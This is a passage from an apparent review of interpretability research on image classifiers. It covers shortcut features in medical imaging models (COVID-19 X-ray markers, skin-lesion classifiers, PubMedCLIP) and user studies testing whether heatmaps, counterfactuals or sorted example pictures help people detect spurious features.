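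Researchers found one such difference without a heatmap. A network had separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, whose files had inverted colours and distinctive text.

### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

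In the first months of the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and all the negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis exactly.

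The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using a black one. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows from the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

The researchers then generated altered X-rays with CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and another to do the reverse. A picture that goes through both should come back unchanged. The translations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders. CycleGAN is trained on the pictures without using the classifier, so by itself it reveals only correlated features. The classifiers' outputs changed reliably on the translated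 X-rays, but so many features had changed at once that this didn't show which ones mattered.

The researchers also edited pictures by hand. When they swapped the left–right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders up to the top border, where they tend to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are results for individual pictures, not average effects, but they show that changing specific features changed the classifier's output, which neither the heatmaps nor the translations could show.

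The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a second dataset, collected around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling don't seem to explain it.

#### What a test at another hospital can miss

The half of the performance that carried over to the new hospital may not all come from real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex as evidence and still perform well at the new hospital. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did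 not measure this share directly.

Zech and colleagues describe a spurious feature that could go unnoticed in tests at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of the condition often show one. A network that only detects tubes would score well wherever doctors follow this practice, but it would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis.

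*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to find shortcuts without heatmaps. It uses "detectives", networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found both properties in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It can show that a feature correlates with the label, but not whether a model uses that feature, and it only works for features for which someone has built a detective. However, it can detect sharpness, the kind of property that heatmaps handled worst in the experiments with planted features.

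### Skin-lesion classifiers, as dermatologists described them

In a photograph of a mole, the colour, the pattern of pigment and the border all lie in the same place, so a heatmap that highlights the mole can't separate them. Nor can a heatmap isolate a colour cast, which covers the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for consumers. The team tested the classifiers on 20,260 images taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope and on 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

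For each classifier and dataset, the researchers trained a generator that turns a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, helps avoid mistaking changes the generator makes to every picture for changes that affect the classifier. The researchers also modified the training so that the generator should alter a property only if doing so changes the classifier's output.

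Two dermatologists then worked independently through thousands of pairs in random order, blinded to reduce bias. They chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and in nearly all cases it counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. But the skin around the lesion also mattered:

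- Hair usually counted as evidence for a benign lesion in the dermatoscope images, but sometimes for melanoma in clinical photographs.
- Visible skin grooves made two of the classifiers more likely to answer "benign".
- Darker surrounding skin in clinical photographs counted towards melanoma, most clearly for a classifier trained only on light skin.
- A pinker picture counted towards "benign" for one classifier and towards melanoma for another.

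Of these, the pink tint was the easiest to test on its own, because software can shift a picture's colours without altering anything else. The researchers did this to all 20,260 dermatoscope images, and the classifiers' outputs moved in the directions expected from the counterfactuals. The largest average effect was a drop of 0.17 in one classifier's output. The researchers had no reliable way to change most other properties, such as an irregular network of pigment, on their own, so the evidence for those still depends on the generator.

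The audit also can't determine whether the darker skin in the counterfactuals reflects skin tone or poor lighting, because the generator may mix the two. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin. Dermatologists can only report differences they can see and name. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure could miss patterns peculiar to a network.

Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed most with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. Someone who chose among the five classifiers by how sensible their counterfactuals looked would have picked a less accurate one.

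### Faults inherited from pretrained models

Many medical classifiers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that has already learned to represent images, often without diagnostic labels. A developer with few X-rays of a new disease can train a small classifier on top of it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tried this with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions. Their COVID-19 X-rays came from the web collection that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had used, and their negative X-rays came from the same collection and from NIH.

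The resulting classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH picture correctly but wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the negative test pictures from the web collection, which is about ten errors in only 25 pictures.

Since a foundation model doesn't give a diagnosis, there is no class score for a heatmap to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why the model considers two pictures similar. It represents each picture as a list of features $\Phi_k$, and the similarity is the sum of the products $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to every feature in both pictures and combines the results:

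$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying each location in one picture by each location in the other. This produces lines that connect matching regions. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the strongest lines joined the text printed on both. This could explain the false alarms, because negative X-rays from the same collection may have similar text. Kauffmann and colleagues support this explanation with examples, but they tested repairs on models other than PubMedCLIP.

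The evidence for the original CLIP is stronger. BiLRP showed that it matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the image. When the researchers inserted a logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the feature maps that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not rely on the logo but represented photographs of fish mainly by the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude from these differences that training methods play an important role, along with uneven training data. Text helps CLIP match pictures to captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of one photograph, which often have a person in the middle.

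A fault like this in a foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it, but someone who repairs the foundation model may not have to repair each classifier separately.

### Does a heatmap that misses the lesion reveal a fault?

Heatmaps are appealing in medicine because they could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots (Harvard Medical School, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps from seven attribution methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings, to show how far experts agree.

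They used two measures. *Intersection over union* divides the area two outlines share by the area either covers. The *hit rate* is the share of cases in which the hottest pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM generally did best, but in the July 2022 version of the study it was still 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for collapsed lung tissue and consolidation.

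Medical devices such as tubes and wires show the difficulty best. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest pixel lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Perhaps the network relied on something that accompanies devices. Or perhaps it saw the tubes and Grad-CAM failed to trace them. Saporta and colleagues work through the combinations:

| | Heatmap shows what the model uses | Heatmap does not show it |
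|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the finding** | Correct region | Wrong region |
| **Model uses something else** | Wrong region | Usually the wrong region |

Three of the four combinations produce a bad heatmap. In one of those three, the model is sound, so a developer who trusted the heatmap would reject a good model.

A rough calculation shows how little a single miss reveals. Suppose one in ten device detectors relies on something other than the device. Suppose also that heatmaps miss the device in 95% of pictures for these detectors, and in 64% of pictures for sound ones, about the rate in the benchmark. The probability that a detector is faulty, given one miss, is then

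$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.64}\approx 0.14$$

The miss has raised the probability from 10% to 14%. More misses add little if they all have the same cause, such as a coarse heatmap.

The heatmaps' coarseness is a likely cause. Grad-CAM's map had 14 by 14 cells, and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide. Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, as one would expect if low resolution were the problem. Heatmaps also did better when the network was more confident. But neither pattern rules out a spurious feature, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the errors came from the models or the heatmaps.

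The COVID-19 audit addressed this ambiguity by changing the suspected feature. If a heatmap highlights a marker and swapping the marker changes the model's diagnosis, the apparent reliance on the marker can't be due only to a poor heatmap.

Another approach is to build the map into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a chest X-ray network that works patch by patch and produces its own maps. It compares these with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network, using the same radiologists' outlines. To the extent that such a map is the calculation itself, when it misses the outlined region, the miss comes from the model rather than the explanation method. Like Attri-Net, though, MedicalPatchNet doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing classifier.

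### Medical counterfactuals since 2025

Generated counterfactuals raise the same question of blame, since a strange change may come from the classifier or from the generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid the generator altogether. Suppose a classifier finds no tumour in a brain scan. Their method looks for a small change that would make it find one:

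1. It picks the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour".
2. It takes a minimal set of pixels from that scan that are enough for the label when everything else is masked. A separate tool has found these pixels beforehand.
3. It places a small rectangle on the original scan, at the centre of where those pixels were, and shifts the values inside it step by step towards theirs.
4. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

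If the classifier had recognised the similar scan by a mark in the corner, the rectangle would land in that corner and the edit would expose the fault. A clinician can also choose where the rectangle goes, to test whether a particular structure is enough to change the classifier's answer. The researchers applied the method to 560 brain images and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative. They report that its edits stay closer to the original than those of generative methods.

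Kelly and colleagues deliberately don't require the result to look like a real disease. This makes sense for an audit, but it brings back the risk of adversarial examples. A small patch of odd values may change the classifier's output without showing anything that would appear in a real scan.

Other researchers still use generators. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes diffusion models that show how a healthy patient's retina would have to look for a classifier to find disease. Its suggested uses include training medical staff and educating patients, for which the picture should show the disease correctly. An auditor also needs to see the classifier's mistakes. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to tissue images in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. An audit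 of a tissue classifier would have to check whether it relies on staining, since Delzer and Bender cite networks that "detected" cancer from the staining patterns of a particular scanner or laboratory.

Few of these methods have been tested with clinicians. Of the four audits, only the one of skin-lesion classifiers had clinicians read the explanations systematically. The clinicians were asked what differed between two pictures, but not whether the pictures helped them judge a biased model's advice. Kelly and colleagues mainly evaluate whether the classifier's prediction changes and how closely the edited image resembles the original.

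### Why published audits look so successful

All four audits found something, but this doesn't show how often an audit would find a fault. Suppose 100 teams each audit a faulty model, 20 find the fault, and only those 20 publish. Readers would see 20 successes and no failures, as they would if auditing always worked and only 20 teams had tried it. A team that finds nothing also can't easily tell whether its model is sound or its method missed the problem.

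The auditors also had good reasons to look where they did, which made their task easier than that of a developer with X-rays from one hospital and no particular suspicion. Zech and colleagues knew that pneumonia was almost 30 times as common in one hospital's X-rays as in the other's. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee chose a dataset in which the source and the diagnosis coincided. Kauffmann and colleagues returned to the same web collection, and earlier researchers had reported that classifiers recognise garbage trucks by a logo.

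The audit covers only the skin-lesion classifiers that the researchers could obtain or rebuild, because the developers of several others declined to share their full models. It is unknown whether those other classifiers are better or worse than the ones audited.

In experiments with planted hospital tags, researchers can count misses because they know the fault is there. To estimate the rate for real medical models, auditors would have to announce which models they plan to examine and publish the results even when they find nothing.

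## Can people use heatmaps to find a spurious feature they were not told about?

The medical auditors had reason to suspect a fault before they computed any explanation. Most people who receive a trained classifier have no such suspicion, so a heatmap helps them only if they notice something odd in it and understand what it means. In experiments, heatmaps have helped people considerably when the spurious feature was snow behind wolves, but much less in other cases.

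### The wolf classifier

The most hopeful result comes from the 2016 study that introduced LIME. It showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate machine learning course, a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

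| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Every student saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group that only looked at the photographs a second time. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier worked. Twelve had already mentioned it after seeing ten photographs, two of which revealed the rule. The explanations probably caused much of the rise to 25, but this design can't show how much.

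Finding a spurious feature also doesn't always lead someone to reject the model. In the end, only two students had not mentioned snow, but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one trusted it despite suspecting that it used the background.

### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with comparison groups. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz and attention checks. Instead of asking whether people trusted a classifier, they measured how well people could predict its answers:

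1. The participant studies five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and, in most groups, a heatmap.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's answer for seven new photographs. These have no heatmaps, but the five earlier examples stay available.
3. Both steps repeat twice with new photographs.

The researchers left out heatmaps in the second step because a heatmap can reveal the answer. If a method coloured every "wolf" picture red, participants could predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

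Each person belonged to one group of about 30, which saw either no explanations, heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, or uninformative maps. The *usefulness ratio* compares a group's accuracy with that of the group without explanations. If $a_s$ is the accuracy with explanations after session $s$, and $b_s$ the accuracy without them, then

$$U = \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3}{b_1+b_2+b_3}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the explanations helped. For Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, it is $(77.6+85.7+84.1)/(55.7+66.2+62.9) = 1.34$.

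The first of three tasks used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. The second used a network that sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confuses. For the wolf and fox tasks, the researchers chose photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who just named the animal correctly would therefore predict only 50% of the classifier's answers. Bold figures are significantly better than those for no explanation.

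| Explanation | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the wolf task, average accuracy was 62% without explanations and 82% with Grad-CAM. If we assume that people who found the rule got every answer right and everyone else got half right, then roughly 23% would have found it without explanations and 65% with Grad-CAM. About a third would therefore have missed it even with the best heatmaps and a very visible feature.

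Ratios from different tasks are hard to compare because the maximum possible ratio depends on how accurate people are without explanations. For the leaves, accuracy without explanations was 75%, so no method could have scored above 1.33. The best methods raised accuracy to 85%.

The uninformative maps highlighted whatever stands out in a photograph, without using the classifier. If heatmaps worked only by making people look more carefully, these maps should have helped too, but they made little difference. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Ratios of 0.95 and 0.94 are weak evidence for that, especially as the ratio for the leaves was slightly above 1.

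### Where, not what

Colin and colleagues tested whether less faithful heatmaps could explain why nothing helped with the foxes. They used the pixel-removal test, a common measure of faithfulness, and found that it didn't explain the result. On the other two tasks, the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful to people, and two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better.

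Faithfulness may still matter. The comparison covers only six methods per task, and the uninformative maps, which had nothing to do with the classifier, didn't help anyone. A cautious conclusion is that developers can't tell from a high score on these measures which heatmap people will learn from.

The researchers also checked whether the fox heatmaps were too complicated, estimating each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful on one task, but the fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

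Their preferred explanation is that heatmaps show which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part. With wolves and huskies, the location is nearly enough to identify the spurious feature because one background is white and the other is green, but location helps much less when the heatmap highlights a fox's ears.

To check this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method highlighted and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using a network-based measure that approximates human judgements. The scores, where higher means more similar, ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across methods and tasks, the heatmaps were less useful when the patches were more alike.

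The evidence fits the explanation but is only a correlation, and the three tasks also differed in other ways, such as the network and the kind of feature it used. The Integrated Gradients result for the leaves doesn't fit well, because the highlighted patches scored 0.41, as high as any fox score, but the method still helped significantly. So there is no clear level of similarity at which heatmaps stop working.

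*CRAFT* (2022) tests this more directly by adding the missing information. The method, by some of the same researchers, breaks down a network's internal activity into recurring concepts. It shows cropped pictures that illustrate each concept and a heatmap of where the concept appears. In the same experiment, it scored 1.53 on wolves and huskies (equivalent to 94% accuracy), 1.15 on leaves, and 0.87 on foxes.

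Showing people the concepts the network uses therefore helped most where heatmaps already worked, but did not help where, according to the researchers, people needed it most. The concepts may have been too coarse to show how the network distinguishes two kinds of fox. The network's mistakes may also have followed no rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 photographs, in which case a better display would not have helped.

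In the table, the input gradient was one of the two least useful methods for the wolves but one of the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins, while Grad-CAM and occlusion suit large areas such as a snowy background. A developer who doesn't know which feature the model uses can't tell in advance which kind of method will suit it, and may have to try both.

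### A repeat of the experiment in 2025

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 465 people. They used wolves and foxes again, but replaced the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf dataset was no longer available. Their own method, VisionLogic, finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. It then blurs parts of the picture until each feature switches off, and draws boxes around those parts.

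| Explanation | Wolf or husky | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Uninformative map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only for the wolves, where accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. As in the original experiment, the uninformative maps did not help.

CRAFT's ratio on the wolf task fell from 1.53 to 0.89. Geng and colleagues displayed every method's explanations as boxes to make the comparison fair, which may have removed much of the information CRAFT normally gives about each concept. If so, the drop fits the "where, not what" account. But each paper also found its own method best, and the wolf-task groups had only 25 to 40 people, so a test by researchers with no method of their own would be valuable.

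The fox results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. People without explanations predicted 86% of the network's answers, compared with 60% in the original experiment, so the new photographs were probably much easier. Geng and colleagues also point out that scores tend to bunch up near 100%, which violates an assumption of the tests used in earlier papers, so they used rank-based tests instead. Their experiment did not include Grad-CAM or other ordinary heatmaps, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the ratio of 1.34.

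### Networks with more classes

The wolf classifier had two possible outputs and one obvious bias. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) doubted that results from such a simple case would carry over to more complex networks. They tested a network that detected 20 kinds of object, such as cats, horses and trains, and could find several in one photograph.

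The 64 participants had technical backgrounds and earned a bonus for each correct prediction. For each of 14 photographs, they predicted whether the network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. As a guide, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's answers: six correct detections, three animals it missed, and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

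Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, and those without predicted 55.1%. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Seeing the network's numerical scores had no significant effect, and neither scores nor heatmaps made people more confident.

Participants struggled most to predict the network's mistakes, which someone looking for spurious features needs to anticipate. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their experiment wasn't designed to compare these types of answer, and the result for each type of error comes from only four photographs.

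The researchers also asked participants which features the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features people named were things they could point to on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned the background, colours and image quality more often. Nobody knew which features the network really used, so the people who saw heatmaps may have been right to focus on these. But this focus could also be a problem in a search for spurious features, because a heatmap can't mark blur or poor lighting as a separate region and may lead people to stop considering them.

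*AtomEx* (2026) reported similar results with another kind of explanation and a newer type of network, a vision transformer. Participants used scorecards that add up points for visible properties to predict the model's yes-or-no answers. Their predictions matched the model's answers on 60.4% of photographs, where guessing would give 50%. On three photographs, the scorecard gave a "yes" but the model's answer was "no". Participants matched the model in only 30.0% of these cases, because most followed the scorecard. People can therefore be wrong about a model even when they understand an explanation of it correctly.

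Another study of recent models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), asked participants to click on places in pictures and scored the clicks against heatmaps. The heatmaps were the answer key, so the scores don't show whether heatmaps help anyone find a fault.

### Would people recommend a faulty model?

Alongside their measurements of heatmaps for planted features, Adebayo and colleagues studied how 200 people decide whether to use a model, which is a different task from predicting its answers. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. Some ratings were for a sound model and others for a model that relied on a planted feature.

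The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
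|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training pictures | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the model. With a warning, only TCAV did, with a median rating of 2. TCAV may have helped because it scores named concepts, so people who already suspected a tag could look for its name instead of searching for the tag in a speckled map.

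A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant neither recommended nor rejected the model. Some participants may still have had strong views, since ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have a median of 3 even though two of the five people firmly rejected the model. The rating also doesn't show whether anyone noticed the planted feature, because a confusing heatmap could make people cautious too.

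People who saw training pictures gave both the sound model and the faulty one a 3, so their lower rating of the faulty model may have reflected general caution. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people who had received no warning gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, which suggests that some of them noticed a difference. This is slightly more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion.

But the evidence for this is weak. The researchers compared each explanation with no explanation, but didn't compare the sound model with the faulty one. A median of whole-number ratings can also shift by a full point when only a few people change their ratings. In the group that received a warning but no explanation, the faulty model even did better than the sound one, by 4 to 3, which suggests that a one-point difference can be unreliable.

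### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways that affect how easy it was to find the feature.

| Experiment | Feature | Classes | Hints | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME study | Snow | 2 | Two visible errors and a question about how the classifier works | 12 of 27 mention snow before, 25 after |
| Colin and colleagues, wolves | Snow or grass | 2 | Many visible errors | Accuracy from 62% to 82% with Grad-CAM |
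| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Unknown | 2 | Many visible errors | No improvement |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Unknown | 20 | Examples of errors | Accuracy from 55% to 61% |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Planted | 10 | None for one group, a warning for the other | With SmoothGrad, median rating from 4 to 3 in both groups |

The clearest difference is how obvious the feature was. Snow covers a large area, has a familiar name and looks nothing like grass, so people can easily identify it once a heatmap draws attention to it. For the foxes, people had to discover a subtle property of the animal's body. Results from other research are also uneven. Müller reports several studies in which people performed at chance for certain objects or attribution methods.

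Hints probably also helped participants in the two wolf experiments. Nobody told them about the snow, but they saw the classifier make mistakes and were asked to work out how it reached its answers. Someone who receives a model with high test accuracy may have neither hint. A general warning was not enough in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where people using SmoothGrad gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with or without one.

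By now, the wolf example may itself alert people to look for spurious features. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe the wolves in snow, then ask participants to mark concepts that don't focus on the correct object. This is sensible preparation for people who have to repair a model, but it means the study can't show what they would have noticed without the example. Researchers who repeat the wolf experiment with machine learning students today would also need to check how many already know the answer.

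A spurious feature is harder to come across when there are more classes. With two classes, one rule about snow explains every answer. In a ten-class network, a planted tag affects one class, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for that class on a picture that contains the tag. If a developer looks at five random pictures from classes of equal size, the chance that none comes from the affected class is $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$ with two classes and $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ with ten.

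People can't always find a spurious feature by looking at the model's errors. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on pictures with a planted red patch mislabelled a sheep as a cow. That photograph had no patch, so its Grad-CAM heatmap couldn't show one. The patch appeared only when the researchers mapped the important regions of the training picture that had most influenced the answer.

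Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. Colin and colleagues measured only how well people could predict the classifier's output. A person who has learned that the classifier labels snowy images "wolf" can do this perfectly while believing that snow is reasonable evidence for a wolf. The ratings collected by Adebayo and colleagues measured only willingness to recommend the model, and a person who gives a low rating may have no idea what is wrong with it. The LIME study recorded both what people noticed and whether they trusted the model, but it had 27 participants and no comparison group.

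## Do counterfactuals, contrasts or plain examples help people more than heatmaps?

Researchers have compared counterfactuals, contrastive heatmaps and sets of examples with no explanation, ordinary heatmaps and well-arranged examples. A method that beats one of these alternatives may not beat the others. For example, an explanation can help people more than no explanation but no more than a page of photographs shown with the model's answers. This last comparison matters to developers because anyone who can run a classifier can sort its pictures by score without computing an explanation.

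### Invented animals with planted features

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes of invented animals a network had learned to use. Their image generator, Two4Two, builds each animal from four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs slides along the spine, inward for a "Peeky" and outward for a "Stretchy". On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies have positions from 0.48, so either animal can have a position between these values. The generator can also independently vary the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour.

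The overlap gives a network a reason to use other evidence, and the researchers planted two features for it to find:

- **Colour.** Where the leg positions overlapped, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Further from the overlap, the colours gradually became random.
- **Shape.** Animals whose legs were clearly inward had mostly cubic blocks, and those whose legs were clearly outward had mostly round ones. In the overlap the shape was random, so it gave no help where a network most needed it.

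Background and posture were unrelated to the class. The trained network classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. To find out what it relied on, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the logit changed. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in those changes that a linear relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
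|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

Making an animal bluer tends to push the score towards "Peeky", whereas bending it raises the score in some pictures and lowers it in others. If attributes count as relevant only when changing them tends to push the score in one direction, then legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not. This standard is debatable. Bending an animal flipped almost as many answers as changing its shape did and changed the logit slightly more, so someone who called posture relevant was not entirely wrong.

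### Three displays of one model

Each participant saw one of three displays, and every display contained 50 pictures:

- **Sorted pictures.** Random pictures stood in five columns according to their logit, from "very certain" for one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other.
- **Counterfactual series.** Each row showed one picture changing step by step as the network's answer moved from one animal towards the other.
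- **Concepts.** An automatic method looked for recurring patterns in the network's activity. Example pictures illustrated each pattern, with the matching regions highlighted.

The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, because it was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features $z$ back into a picture. Its logit is $f(z) = w\cdot z + b$, so a step of size $\alpha$ along the weights $w$ has a known effect:

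$$f(z+\alpha w) - f(z) = \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

If $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 4, a step of 0.5 raises the logit by 2. The method needs no separate generator, so it avoids the biases one could introduce. For example, Stable Diffusion might add a feeder to a hummingbird picture.

All participants held an academic degree. They watched three tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They rated each of the five attributes "relevant" or "irrelevant" and gave a written reason. The researchers removed 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

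| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

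Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures (p = 0.44). The sorted pictures left room for improvement, since only 49% of the 43 people in a preliminary study recognised from them that colour mattered.

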